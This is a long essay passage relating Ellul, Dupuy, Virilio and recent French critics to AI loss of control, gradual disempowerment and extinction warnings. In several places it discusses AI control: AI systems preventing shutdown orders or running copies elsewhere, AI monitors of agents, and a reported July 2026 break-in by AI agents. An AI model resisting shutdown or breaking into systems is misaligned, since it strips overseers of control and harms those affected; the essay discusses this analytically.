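**Autonomy** results from all the other traits. According to Ellul, technical change drives economic and political change much more than the other way round. He also thought that technique had become morally autonomous because people no longer judged it by any standard except efficiency. For instance, a school system might find that an AI tutor raises exam marks but never ask whether children ought to learn from a person, because no test can answer that question.

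### Computers and the technical system

In 1954 Ellul described a society full of techniques. By 1977 he thought they were joining into a single system, and in *The Technological System* (1980), the English version of his second book on the subject, he attributes this to the computer. He argues that techniques had previously developed separately in fields such as transport, administration and research, and that the committees and agencies set up to coordinate them were too rigid. Computers let each part receive information from the others and adjust to it. His examples include air traffic control and paying civil servants, a task that a single machine could take over from all the ministries. He also foresaw that offices would merge their separate files on each citizen.

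Ellul insisted on studying the network of computers rather than any one machine. This was a good judgement for 1977, when few computers were connected. AI agents now extend the network further, since one agent can operate many programs that their makers never designed to work together.

He was much less reliable on what computers could do. He wrote that chess-playing machines were still a fantasy, that machine translations were "perfectly unintelligible" according to the critics he trusted, and that computers had not advanced mathematics "by even one jot". He also thought no computer could react in the best way to events its programmer had not foreseen. Computers have since beaten the best human chess players, they translate well, and AI has proved theorems that no mathematician had proved.

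These mistakes matter because Ellul used the limits of computers to dismiss the idea of a rebellious robot. He thought computers would not become people's rivals because they did a job no human had ever done, connecting techniques to each other. He called talk of the robot as servant or rebel "a bunch of fancies". But an AI system that can write, plan and act in place of a person is a rival of sorts, so his reasons for not worrying about the individual machine have not lasted as well as his account of the network.

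Ellul also thought that the technical system lacked feedback. When a technique does harm, people rarely change it. They usually add another technique to deal with the damage. Much AI safety research fits this description, because researchers train AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Ellul would presumably have seen this as more self-augmentation, but the monitoring may still be useful.

### What Ellul meant by bluff

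The "bluff" in Ellul's *Le bluff technologique* (1988) is the way people talk about technology, not a failure of technology to work. They present it as the answer to every problem and the only serious subject for the future, and they leave out its drawbacks. Ellul replied that all technical progress involves some loss, that it raises more problems than it solves, that its harmful effects come with the good ones, and that many of its effects are unforeseeable.

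Promises that AI will soon cure most diseases are an obvious candidate for bluff in Ellul's sense. Such a promise can be true and still be bluff if it leaves out whatever else AI brings along with the cures. Warnings of extinction could also be bluff if they persuade people that only AI and the few companies that build it matter. These warnings may still be true, so calling them bluff does not settle whether AI is dangerous.

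Ellul grew more pessimistic during the 1980s. In a 1982 book that Vandenbroeck quotes, he still hoped for a revolution that would use the positive potential of modern techniques to set people free. By 1988 he thought that people had missed their chance, and that the power of computers was one reason.

### Heystee's argument that control is already lost

Heystee applies Ellul to the warnings of Nick Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety. The paper calls something out of control if it acts against human interests or purposes and people have no obvious way to bring it back in line with them. Heystee argues that modern society pursues efficiency rather than ends that people have thought about and chosen. On this view, schools and employers train people to want what is efficient, and those who choose otherwise end up on the margins, where they change little. Heystee concludes that society as a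 whole is already out of control, and that what Bostrom fears for the future "is in fact our present".

Heystee finds three mistakes in the warnings. They assume that the danger will come from a particular machine that someone could identify, confine or switch off, and that people can still steer AI development towards its benefits and away from its dangers. They also place the loss of control in the future, which reassures people that they are in control now. Heystee is willing to take the experts' word that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, but worries that this danger will distract people from what has already happened.

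Heystee calls technique "out of control" but not "rogue", because it does not oppose people. They are mostly willing contributors, and technique shapes their wishes until they agree with it. This weakens the argument, because Heystee defines something as out of control only if it goes against human interests or purposes. The claim therefore holds only if people have interests that differ from what they now want. Ellul could say they do, because he believed as a Christian that people are made for a freedom they can fail to recognise. Readers who do not share that belief need another account of what people have lost.

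It is also not quite fair to accuse the Center for AI Safety of the second mistake. Heystee notes that the Center itself expects competition to push companies towards efficiency at the expense of safety. Its researchers evidently know that steering AI is difficult, but they disagree with Ellul about whether it is still possible.

### "Cannot stop" and "will not stop"

AI safety researchers mean something narrower by loss of control, usually that people cannot stop AI systems with goals of their own. If a government ordered every data centre on its territory to close tomorrow, the machines would stop when engineers cut the power, so the government has control in the safety researchers' sense. It would have lost that control if copies of the AI kept running elsewhere, or if the AI prevented anyone from carrying out the order. Heystee would say that control is already lost, because no government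 would give the order.

Even if Ellul was entirely right about the present, a society that will not stop can still change its mind. The loss of control that safety researchers fear would be a further and much worse loss, because people could no longer stop even if they wanted to. But unwillingness to stop makes that loss more likely, since people who never refuse an efficient method will hand dangerous powers to AI systems as soon as doing so is advantageous.

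*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a process between these two. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they could not run without them. Employers need workers, so workers can bargain. States need taxpayers and soldiers, so rulers have a reason to listen to citizens. If AI fills these roles more cheaply, the people who run these institutions will need everybody else less and less, and votes and purchases will carry less weight. Losses in one area also speed up losses in others, for example when companies with few employees use their wealth to lobby for laws that favour AI. This can happen without any AI rebelling or even having goals. Each employer who replaces a worker may be acting sensibly, yet humanity could permanently lose its influence over the future.

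This sounds like Ellul, but he and Kulveit's group disagree about the past. Kulveit and colleagues think that people still have influence because others need them. Ellul thought that people had lost control while factories and offices still needed millions of them. In the decades he was describing, though, French workers won paid holidays, social security and a shorter working week. This favours Kulveit and colleagues, since it suggests that people whose labour was needed could insist on what they wanted. Ellul might have answered that rested and healthy workers produce more, and that industrial society also provided mass entertainment because it made city life bearable. Both explanations probably contain some truth, but if workers won these gains mainly through bargaining power, AI would be a break with the past and not merely the latest stage of technique.

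The practical advice also differs. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how far economies and governments still depend on people, and people to protect their influence while they have it. Nobody can measure the autonomy of technique this way, and on Ellul's account people have little influence left to protect.

### Dupuy's catastrophe in slow motion

Dupuy's 2022 essay about a slow catastrophe grew out of a discussion about how to translate the title of James Howard Kunstler's book *The Long Emergency* into French. He suspected that "emergency" here meant a drawn-out crisis rather than something urgent, and he found support in an American radio programme on which scientists discussing the melting of the permafrost used "long emergency" and "slow-motion disaster" interchangeably. Dupuy is alarmed that people are likely to respond to climate change mostly by adapting to it, because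 preventing it would take a cultural and political revolution. Once there is no snow in the Alps, he writes, Thomas Mann will seem an exotic author. The people of Easter Island survived the loss of their trees but lost their society and its gods.

Ellul and Dupuy both fear that people will adapt so well that they no longer notice what they have lost. In Dupuy's account they grow poorer and more oppressed, whereas in Ellul's they grow richer and are mostly satisfied. AI could produce either outcome. Ellul's would be harder to recognise, because each step would look like an improvement, and someone who has never made a difficult decision without AI may not see why anybody would want to.

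Dupuy adds that a slow catastrophe can end suddenly. His example is Bernard Madoff, the American financier who for years paid his old clients with money from new ones. Madoff knew that the fraud had to collapse but, like Mandelbrot's sailor in the fog, he had more reason to expect it to last another year with each year it survived. Dupuy mentions AI only in passing in this essay, but a gradual handover of decisions to AI could go the same way. Banks, hospitals and armies might rely on it without trouble for years while the staff who could do the work by hand retired. If a serious fault then occurred, nobody would be able to take over. Forecasts of a gradual loss of control and of a sudden one are therefore compatible, because the first can lead to the second.

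### Techniques that people gave up

In 1954 Ellul wrote that people inevitably use everything technical once they have it, whether it is good or bad. Vandenbroeck connects this with Gabor's law, which holds that whatever people can do, they will do. She thinks that Ellul could have predicted that the open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in AI development, would have no effect.

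The letter's failure is weak evidence for the theory, because competition explains it equally well. Techniques that people abandoned or restricted provide a better test.

Some of these cases fit the theory. Airlines retired the supersonic Concorde in 2003 largely for reasons of efficiency, because it cost too much to run. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but the chemical industry could develop substitutes.

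Other cases do not fit Ellul's idea that technique runs itself. Austria finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf in the 1970s, but in 1978 its voters narrowly decided not to switch it on, and it has never produced nuclear power. Many countries ban human cloning, and nobody is known to have cloned a person, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. The most important case is the atomic bomb, which no country has used in war since August 1945, even though the United States and Russia have had thousands.

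*Through the Lens of Jacques Ellul*, Azimi's post for a summer school on law and technology, compares life under the nuclear threat with life among digital systems. Azimi notes that states control nuclear weapons and have signed treaties about them, while AI spreads easily across borders and people can install it at home. These differences may make AI harder to restrict than nuclear weapons. But if so, how hard a technology is to restrict depends on how easily it spreads and how many people hold it, and Ellul's theory does little to explain such differences because it treats technique as a single whole.

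A defender of Ellul can explain all the awkward cases. Austria refused to use a nuclear power station, but it buys electricity from neighbours that have them. Few people want to clone themselves. Governments use their nuclear weapons every day, to threaten each other. These answers are reasonable, but together they make the theory almost impossible to refute. If both Austria's refusal and France's dozens of nuclear power stations confirm the theory, it does not help anyone predict what people will do about AI.

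Ellul's theory would be easier to test if it predicted, for example, that rival powers will never give up a cheap and effective method for decades unless they have a better one. A lasting international limit on the power of AI systems would refute this version, provided that AI was still improving when governments imposed the limit. A failed limit would be weaker evidence for the theory, since people who blame competition also expect many such agreements to fail. Offering a binding agreement that everyone trusted would distinguish the two explanations. Companies driven only by competition should accept it, while Ellul would expect everyone, including governments, to find reasons to keep building more powerful AI.

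### The charge of determinism

The most common criticism of Ellul is that he leaves people out. In 1977 he quoted a version of it from the philosopher Henri Lefebvre, who saw many separate techniques with different purposes and no system joining them. On this view, there are only people who invent, buy and use things, and who could act differently.

Ellul accepted that people make choices, but he defended leaving those choices out as a scientific simplification. He argued that physicists ignore disturbances to find a law, even though no experiment matches it exactly. He said the classical economists had likewise ignored human beings, and that Marx could not have criticised the economy without their work. Ellul was describing the canvas on which people act, he said, not everything they do. He also said that the system was neither closed nor complete and left a large margin for chance.

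This is a fair defence of the method, but a physicist can say roughly how large the disturbances are. Ellul gives no idea how much human choice changes the result, which is what his critics want to know. He also said that most intellectuals denied the system out of a "panicky reflex", because it threatened their belief in human freedom. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't answer Lefebvre.

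Heystee offers a different defence. Since modern technique arose from a coincidence, it is not humanity's fate, and Ellul allowed that individuals can resist it. If enough did, they might change the direction of society in ways nobody can foresee. In the foreword to the American edition of his first book, Ellul said that events would happen as he described *if* people gave up their responsibility. His forecast is therefore a conditional warning, and he hoped that people would prove it wrong. Anyone who reads him this way cannot claim that technique is permanently out of control. Heystee's argument about AI then also becomes a warning, though about a danger that has already begun.

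### Renouncing power

Ellul's ethics start from the same view of technique. *Jacques Ellul on Technique As An Obstacle To Ethics* (The Frailest Thing, 2018) excerpts a 1983 essay in which he argued that the ethical problem concerns the whole system and not "some particular technical object". By this argument, asking whether one chatbot is safe would not address the ethical problem. He proposed an ethic of "non-power", in which people agree not to do everything they are able to do. Non-power differs from weakness because only someone who has a power can renounce it.

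Vandenbroeck explains how Ellul thought individuals could live this way. Ellul believed modern people treat technique as sacred, and wanted them to profane it by deliberately choosing what is inefficient, such as prayer, contemplation, slowness and time with other people. His own public work was mostly local. According to *Technique and Control*, he gave up on national politics in 1947, and later worked with young people in trouble with the law and campaigned against nuclear power stations. Azimi draws a milder lesson, that lawyers should learn to recognise when not to adopt a digital tool.

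None of this would do much about a superintelligence that somebody else is building, since a family that does without AI at home has no influence on a company's data centre. Non-power would matter far more if powerful people practised it. A company that decided not to release a more capable model, or a government that decided not to train one, would be doing what Ellul asked. The signatories of the 2023 letter were in effect asking for six months of non-power.

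Ellul's ethic does not tell these people what to do about rivals who renounce nothing. In the worst kind of AI race, one company's restraint changes neither the risk nor what its rivals do. Ellul would probably have rejected this objection, because someone who asks what renunciation will achieve is already judging it by its efficiency. A Christian who acts on principle can take that position, but a government minister responsible for other people's lives can hardly avoid asking what renunciation will achieve.

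## Inventions that bring their own accidents

Ellul thought that technique runs itself, but he did not say precisely how it could when people make every decision in it. Dupuy worked on an explanation drawn from cybernetics in the 1980s, long before his book on catastrophe. He later worried about engineers who build machines they do not expect to understand. The French urban theorist Paul Virilio started from accidents instead, and held that every invention brings a new kind of accident.

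### The von Foerster conjecture

In 1976 Ivan Illich held a seminar in Cuernavaca, Mexico, on institutions that grow until they defeat their own purpose. One participant was Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist who had edited the proceedings of the main cybernetics conferences. Chavalarias (2015) recounts in *Rencontre improbable entre von Foerster et Snowden* that von Foerster offered a guess about why people lose control of such institutions. The links between members of a group are rigid if an observer who knows what everyone else is doing learns little by looking at one more person. Von Foerster guessed that the more rigid the links are, the more the group will seem to its members to move on its own, beyond their control.

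It looks quite different to an outsider, because a group with rigid links is easy to model and predict. The group's behaviour still consists only of what its members do, including how they react to predictions about it.

A simple vote, which is not von Foerster's example, shows how both views can be right. Suppose that 101 people vote on a proposal and each decides by tossing a coin. Nobody can predict the result, and each voter has about an 8% chance of casting the deciding vote, which is the chance that the other 100 split evenly. Now suppose that a poll shows the proposal ahead and each person follows the poll nine times out of ten. An outsider can predict the result with near certainty and any single vote with 90% accuracy. The chance that one person's vote decides the matter is practically zero, so each voter could truthfully say that the result didn't depend on them, even though their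 votes alone produced it.

Technique may seem to run itself, as Ellul thought it did, because people and companies are so tightly bound to each other that none of them can change its course alone. Dupuy used the conjecture this way in his 2002 book. According to Childs, he described technology there as "self-fulfilling" and sustained by chains of imitation. The heads of AI companies who say they cannot stop the race may likewise be right that none of them can do so alone, but wrong to conclude that AI has a direction of its own. If so, the remedy is to loosen or change the links between companies, for instance through an agreement, whereas Ellul's theory offers no obvious place to start.

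Dupuy noticed the moral side of this on a walk in Colorado, when he found his thirteen-year-old daughter carving her name into the soft rock. He asked her to imagine what would happen if the tens of millions of other visitors did the same. She answered that if the others did as she did, it wasn't her fault. In *Science without Philosophy* (2018), he grants that common sense is on her side, but thinks it is badly suited to harms that result from many tiny acts. An AI company could make the same excuse, but it would be a poor one for a leading company, because its actions are part of the reason its rivals do the same.

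Dupuy and two colleagues, the biophysicist Henri Atlan and the mathematician Moshe Koppel, turned the guess into mathematics. In *Von Foerster's Conjecture*, Koppel, Atlan and Dupuy (1987) modelled the members of a group as probabilistic automata, which are simple machines that change state with given probabilities. They restated the conjecture in terms of information theory, which measures how much one thing reveals about another, and proved it. The proof covers systems of this kind, and whether the result also holds for people depends on how closely they resemble the machines.

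The conjecture may not be von Foerster's. Muniesa (2025), in *Estrangement of Meaning in a Wealth of Information*, found no direct statement of it in von Foerster's published work and concludes that the idea is entirely Dupuy's. This does not affect the proof. Muniesa also finds the approach "nastily robotic", though he thinks that online platforms have made society resemble it. His best illustration compares a bazaar with an electronic auction in which an algorithm sorts anonymous bids. An economist can read everything in the auction and very little in the bazaar, but the people in the bazaar have a much better sense of what is going on around them.

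### What copying does to a group

Chavalarias uses a thought experiment about two identical social networks to show how a group's history can look like fate. Each network starts with one user. From time to time, a user chosen at random from both networks invites a newcomer to join the same network, and the newcomer always accepts. In his simulation, one network's share of users wanders at first and then settles at about 80%, after which nothing seems able to move it. No quality of that network made it win, though an analyst would naturally look for one. If the process started again, the share would settle somewhere else, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. In two runs out of five, one of the networks would end up with more than 80% of the users.

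In his 2005 paper, Dupuy makes a similar point about technology in general. Technical systems are full of positive feedback, in which an effect strengthens its own cause, so a small early fluctuation can grow until it gives the whole system a direction. That direction is "perfectly contingent and perhaps catastrophic", but it looks like destiny to the people inside the system. Dupuy thinks no amount of research could predict it, because the unpredictability comes from how the system is built.

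Chavalarias tests the conjecture against an online music market that Salganik and colleagues set up in 2006. More than 14,000 people listened to songs by unknown bands and could download them. Only some could see how often others had downloaded each song. The more people knew about each other's choices, the more they agreed, but the harder it became to say beforehand which songs would succeed, because separate groups chose different winners. Ormerod and Glass later studied the records as outside observers and found that where influence was strong, a small part of a group's history was enough to predict how it would end.

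Chavalarias regards the two studies together as the first experimental confirmation of the theorem. They support the claim about prediction. They give much weaker support to the claim about how things look to the people inside the system, because they measured downloads and not whether anybody felt powerless.

AI could make the links between people more rigid. Chavalarias, writing about recommendation systems, reported that 60% of purchases on Netflix followed a recommendation. A few AI models now advise very many people about their work, health and money. If the models give everyone similar advice, people who have never met will act alike. The companies that run the models will find these people easier to predict, while the people themselves may feel more and more that things simply happen to them.

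### Machines that surprise their makers

According to Dupuy's Stanford page, *The Mechanization of the Mind*, his history of cybernetics, explains how the field's founders foreshadowed the theory of complexity. Dupuy is particularly interested in John von Neumann's 1948 conjecture that the simplest model of a complex object is the object itself. Nobody can summarise such an object, so the only way to learn what it will do is to let it run.

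Von Neumann took his example from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who calculated in 1906 that finding the prices in a market of 100 people and 700 goods would require solving 70,699 equations. Pareto thought the only practical method was to watch the market. Computers now solve far larger systems, but von Neumann's idea describes AI models rather well. Engineers can inspect every number inside a model, but they still have to run it to find out how it will behave.

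In his essays on nanotechnology from the 2000s, Dupuy argued that the field had changed what engineers want. The engineers he had in mind hoped to start processes that would organise themselves, and would count it a success when the results surprised them. Unlike the sorcerer's apprentice, who loses control by mistake, they would give it up on purpose. He connected this ambition with the ideology of transhumanism. In the 2018 essay he writes that the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science produced a wish to reach, as fast as possible, a stage of evolution at which conscious machines will replace us.

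Dupuy was writing about nanotechnology, but his description fits AI better. Researchers train a large model and then test it to find out what it can do, and they are often pleased by abilities that nobody planned.

But a machine can surprise people without being dangerous. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, astonished professional players with a move against the champion Lee Sedol, and the only consequence was a lost game. Dangers can also be predictable. Insurers, for example, know fairly accurately how many people will die on the roads next year. A surprising machine becomes dangerous when it can act where people aren't watching and they cannot undo what it does. Dupuy's argument shows that engineers will not foresee everything their machines do, which is a reason to control what the machines can reach, but it doesn't show that the surprises will be catastrophic.

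### Predictive policing

Dupuy's work on software that predicts crime is his closest to AI as people use it. He published versions of it in 2018 and 2019, including the essay *Zadig's paradox* (2019). The title comes from a tale by Voltaire in which Zadig's companion, a hermit, kills a young man. The hermit explains that the young man would have murdered his aunt within a year and Zadig the year after, which he knows because "it was written". But now that the young man is dead, he will never commit the murders.

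PredPol, a Californian company, is the modern hermit. It based its software on a method for predicting earthquake aftershocks. Earthquakes are hard to predict, but aftershocks tend to follow nearby. Similarly, a house that has been burgled once is about twice as likely to be burgled again. In Modesto, one of the first towns to buy the software, burglaries fell by more than a quarter. Critics objected that police officers already know where crimes concentrate. They also argued that PredPol's forecasts could never be proved wrong, because if no crime took place where the software had sent an officer, the company could say that the officer had prevented it.

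Dupuy points out that people may blame a prophet of doom if the disaster comes and laugh at him if it doesn't, whereas PredPol, which sold crime-prediction software, could take credit either way. People who warn about AI are in the prophet's position, while companies that sell safety software may one day be able to take credit as PredPol did.

In practice the police can escape the paradox by keeping some forecasts from their patrols and seeing whether the crimes take place. This works because burglaries are common and each does limited harm. Nobody can run the same trial on human extinction, so the paradox is much more serious for the prophet than for the police.

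Dupuy returned to the subject with the engineer François Lefaudeux in *Big Data* (2019), a report by the ethics committee of France's Académie des technologies. This time they looked at software that picks out individuals. They imagine a city of a million people, of whom 100 will kill or try to kill somebody in the next ten years. The software detects 90% of them and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. Acting on its predictions would prevent 90 of the crimes and imprison about 1,000 innocent people. Even if it wrongly flagged a tenth as many, about 100 innocent people would still go to prison. To check the supplier's figures, scientists would have to follow at least 10,000 cities for ten years.

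Companies that monitor AI agents have the same problem with false alarms. If 100 of a million actions are harmful and the monitor is equally accurate, more than nine out of ten alarms will be false. But a false alarm about a computer command wastes a few minutes of somebody's time, while one in predictive justice could take ten years of an innocent person's life. So false alarms are a very strong argument against predictive justice but a fairly weak one against monitoring AI, as long as people keep checking the alarms.

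Dupuy was arguing more broadly against the belief that enough data makes theory unnecessary. In his example, data show only that smokers get lung cancer more often. If smoking causes the cancer, people should stop, but if a gene causes both the cancer and the wish to smoke, stopping won't help. Someone could use the data to predict cancer in either case, but not to decide whether to stop smoking.

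He also wrote that in complex systems Big Data would sacrifice understanding for an ability to predict that does not exist. That was too dismissive. Language models learn by predicting the next word without being given a theory of language, and AI predicts the shapes of proteins very well although nobody has a full theory of how proteins fold. His criticism still applies in that people who predict without understanding cannot easily tell when their predictions will fail.

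### Dupuy and Grinbaum on recent AI

It is unclear whether Dupuy has said anything substantial about the chatbots and agents that companies have released since late 2022. He mentions AI only in passing in his 2022 article on slow catastrophes. The courses on his Stanford page for the three academic years from 2022 to 2025 are about apocalyptic thinking and enlightened doomsaying.

Alexei Grinbaum, a physicist and philosopher at the CEA, the French atomic energy commission, has gone further into AI. In a 2004 paper on nanotechnology, he and Dupuy argued that nobody can foresee where such a technology will lead, so people should keep assessing it as it develops instead of judging it once at the start. In *Les robots et le mal* ("robots and evil", 2019), Grinbaum proposed that a machine facing a moral dilemma should draw lots. A driverless car that had to hit one of two people would choose at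 random, so nobody could treat it as having made a moral choice. Grinbaum uses unpredictability as a safeguard here, whereas Dupuy treats it as the threat in his essays on nanotechnology.

Grinbaum has since worked on language models with the philosopher Laurynas Adomaitis. They have argued for watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that would let people tell a machine's text from a person's. They have also proposed extending to AI the special review that biologists use for research that could help someone make a weapon. The second proposal addresses the risk of catastrophe more directly, though it deals with misuse by people, not machines that escape control. Neither proposal depends on Dupuy's theory of time.

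### Virilio's accident

Paul Virilio (1932–2018) taught architecture in Paris and wrote mostly about speed. He thought that whoever invents the ship also invents the shipwreck, and that trains brought derailments into the world. He regarded an accident as part of the invention, although people usually see it as interference from outside, and he thought it revealed what the invention was. He wanted people to study accidents as seriously as inventions, and in 2002 he organised an exhibition about them at the Fondation Cartier in Paris.

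Virilio added that the new computer networks would bring a new sort of accident. A ship sinks in one place, but computers that exchange information almost instantly all over the world could fail everywhere at once. He called this the general or integral accident.

The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 fits the first idea well. People have broken into computers for decades, either directly or with programs written for that purpose. A program that works out for itself how to break in could not exist before capable agents did, so the invention brought its own accident.

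It does not fit the second idea, because the agents did limited harm and most of the world's computers went on working. A failure of ordinary software fits much better. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries stopped work the same day. The company withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but by then the computers had crashed.

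The computers ran the same program and updated it automatically, and this rigid connection made the accident possible. Apple and Linux machines did not crash. If many companies come to rely on one AI model, a fault in it would spread in the same way. But most of the computers were working again within days, so people can sometimes recover from an accident that strikes everywhere at once.

The Académie's volume reaches rather similar conclusions, though its passages on accidents do not mention Virilio. The introduction treats it as a law that somebody, somewhere, will use a new tool in the most unpredictable or even the most harmful way, whatever the rules say. In the chapter on finance, Hélène Ploix warns that traders who follow similar algorithms may imitate each other more, and that data systems could turn limited crises into general ones. The introduction also considers a red button for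 stopping an AI system in an emergency, and notes that suddenly stopping one of several connected systems could have serious effects that are hard to foresee.

### Which accidents matter most

Virilio's rule that every invention brings its own accident would have led a reader in 2025 to expect one from AI agents. The reader could not have predicted from it whether the accident would be a break-in, a market crash or a lost file, or how bad it would be. The rule covers both the bicycle and the hydrogen bomb. It gives no probabilities, so it doesn't help a government decide which inventions to worry about first, and it is hard to imagine an event that would refute it.

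It also leaves out the accidents that inventions prevent. Dupuy retells a fable used to teach law at Yale, in which a genie offers a prime minister an invention that will double the country's income in return for 20,000 lives a year. The invention is the car, and the prime minister refuses it in horror. Dupuy thinks people accept road deaths because they see them as statistics, almost as a law of nature, and never as a bargain. In the Académie's report, he and Lefaudeux add a second visit, in which the genie offers to end epidemics that kill hundreds of thousands in return for a few innocent lives a year. The prime minister accepts this invention, which is vaccination. Both inventions bring their own accidents, and the only reason someone might refuse the first and accept the second is the difference in numbers.

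For AI these numbers are mostly missing. Perrier and Lefaudeux note in the same report that nobody knows the probability that AlphaGo will lose to a human. They say this doesn't matter, but that the equivalent figure for software flying an airliner would matter a great deal. They concluded in 2019 that such software could not be certified the way aircraft systems are.

Accidents can also become rarer. Any airliner can still crash, but flying is many times safer than it was fifty years ago, largely because investigators studied each crash and airlines changed their planes and procedures. Virilio would have approved of studying crashes this way. The method works for AI accidents like the one of July 2026, but not for an accident that leaves nobody to investigate it.

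The American sociologist Charles Perrow offered a more useful version of the idea in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He asked whether the parts of a system interact in ways its operators can't foresee, and whether trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. He thought a system with both features, such as a nuclear power station, would eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff were. A university is complicated, but its parts are so loosely connected that trouble usually stays where it starts.

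Perrow's test doesn't give probabilities either, but it does help set priorities. An AI model that helps one person draft letters passes easily, but agents that move a bank's money and deal with other companies' agents faster than anyone can follow do not. Regulators using the test would look at those agents first. They could require delays before large payments, more than one AI supplier, and a tested way to stop the agents.

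## What French critics of technology say about AI catastrophe today

The best-known French critics of AI expect people to stop writing, judging and learning once a machine does these things for them. This harm comes from machines that work, and it worries the critics more than the failures that Virilio and Perrow wrote about. Several of the critics build on Ellul or Anders. Most also think that warnings of human extinction are false or harmful, so people in France who quote the philosophers of catastrophe seldom fear losing control of AI.

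### What people lose when AI works

Éric Sadin, a philosopher born in 1967, has published critical books on digital technology since 2009. The title of his *L'intelligence artificielle ou L'enjeu du siècle* (2018) echoes Ellul's *La Technique ou l'Enjeu du siècle*. In its announcement of his latest book, *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* (2025), the publisher L'Échappée says he is especially well known in Latin America.

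Sadin's book, published in Spanish as *El desierto de nosotros mismos* (2026), opens with a fable about nightingales. Some of the birds announce that nobody needs to practise any more, because automata will now produce songs on request. Nearly all the others accept at once, saying they will have time for other things, which are never specified. Sadin thinks people accepted ChatGPT in the same way after OpenAI released it in November 2022, and that politicians should have called for an outright ban then.

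Sadin blames two centuries of history for this. Utilitarianism taught people to approve of whatever benefits the majority, regardless of what else it brings. Meanwhile, factories took away most workers' chance to use their own skill and judgement. Workers accepted this at first to survive, and later in return for comfort. Sadin counts the paid holidays and public services they won as part of this bargain, though other people would see them as a victory.

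Sadin also holds that once people start to give up an ability, the process is irreversible for all but a few very determined individuals or groups. This is why he speaks of catastrophe. In the autumn of 2025 he said people had two or three years to claim a say, after which it would be permanently too late.

His rule is too strong. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s and started again in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable GPS satellites. But it could do this only because some people still knew how and the academy had a reason to teach the skill. If nobody remembered how to write a clear argument, people might not notice that they needed to relearn it.

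On 10 February 2025, Sadin opened a "counter-summit" at a theatre about 400 metres from the Grand Palais, where the French presidency was hosting heads of state and company bosses for a summit on AI. He had conceived it and organised it with the journalists' union SNJ, according to Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices' *Nous soutenons le contre-sommet de l'IA* (2025). In an article for Green Left, Sadin complained that the official summit was about business and left out education. He wanted to hear instead from teachers whose pupils have ChatGPT do their homework, and from translators whom publishers pay less to correct machine translations. He criticised artists who ask AI companies only for payment, because in doing so they accept that machines should create.

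Sadin wanted each profession to write a charter of minimum demands without waiting for legislators. The subjects he listed did not include loss of control over AI systems. He later said that the event drew a crowd but that the enthusiasm then collapsed. Libération (2025) reported that some people see him as a prophet of doom and others as a clear-sighted whistleblower.

Anne Alombert, the philosopher who called the fear of "digital minds" a mythology, shares many of Sadin's worries but not his wish for a ban. She follows Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020), who thought that people have always stored part of their memory and skill outside their bodies, in tools and writing, so there was never a human nature free of technique. Stiegler called every technique a *pharmakon*, a Greek word that means both remedy and poison, because each one strengthens an ability and weakens it at the same time.

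The word comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*. The god Theuth offers the king of Egypt writing as a remedy for forgetfulness. The king replies that people who rely on writing will stop using their memories and recite things they don't understand. In *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, Alombert finds three dangers in this story. People lose an ability, culture stops developing because everyone repeats what is already written, and sophists grow rich by selling persuasive speeches. She thinks AI brings all three back in a worse form. People now hand over the ability to express themselves as well as their memory. Language models favour the most common ways of saying things, and future models will learn from text that earlier models wrote. Fake accounts can spread falsehoods on an industrial scale.

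Alombert blames the harm on the few companies that own the technique, whereas Ellul thought it was built into the technique itself. Her counterexample is Wikipedia, which also runs on algorithms but leaves the writing, arguing and checking to people.

There is some evidence for the first danger she describes. La Grande Conversation's *Aux miroirs de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), a dialogue with the French official Henri Verdier, mentions an MIT study that found signs of "cognitive debt" in people who wrote essays with ChatGPT. They had more trouble quoting from their own essays than people who wrote unaided. But the study had only 54 participants, and it doesn't show that they lost the ability to write.

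The idea of the pharmakon is less useful for thinking about extinction. Plato's king was worried about what writing does to the people who use it, and nobody had to worry about what writing might do by itself. Alombert says that Simondon's criticism of the robot myth does not deny the dangers of digital technology but shows that people have posed the problem badly. This view leaves little room for dangers from what the systems do without their users.

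### The extinction myth

Gabriel Azaïs goes further and asks what purpose the extinction warnings serve. In *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics*, first published in French in the radical online weekly *Lundi matin*, he sees something new in the statement of May 2023, because makers of a technology usually call it good, or at least neutral, but these said theirs might wipe out humanity.

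Azaïs uses Ellul's work to explain this. Like Heystee, he thinks the warnings treat a loss of control that has already happened as a future event. He adds that the warnings turn this loss into science fiction, so people watch for a machine rebellion and miss the technical system they already live in. Ellul described this effect in 1977, arguing that frightening films about technology show nothing like the real thing, so "we take refuge in the real technological society" and find it reassuring. Azaïs thinks AI mainly threatens to make people behave like machines, by breaking their thinking down into tasks that a computer can measure.

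He thinks the warnings are marketing, but not only marketing. He accepts that Hinton and Bengio are sincere but says this hardly matters, because the fear rests on treating technique as sacred whether or not it is sincere. He finds the idea of AI alignment self-contradictory, because companies make systems as independent as they can and then try to control them with rules.

This last point is a good one, and many people who fear extinction would agree with it. It is an argument for not building such systems. But Azaïs also dismisses proposals to pause, because he thinks moratoriums and laws only help society absorb AI.

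Pièces et main d'œuvre, a Grenoble group that has campaigned against nanotechnology and other research since the early 2000s, calls AI "une machine à rendre con" (a machine for making people stupid) in its foreword to *À propos de l'intelligence artificielle*. The text itself, dated December 2025, is by Cédric Mulet-Marquis, a physicist who teaches in a secondary school. He writes that some people shout about a singularity that will exterminate humanity so that everything else looks harmless by comparison. He also rejects a moratorium, because he doesn't see how waiting one year or ten would solve any of the problems AI poses.

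He worries most that people will obey AI out of habit, as drivers already obey their satellite navigation, and he is right about that. A delay would do little to prevent this, but it could help more with loss of control, because safety researchers would have longer to work on it.

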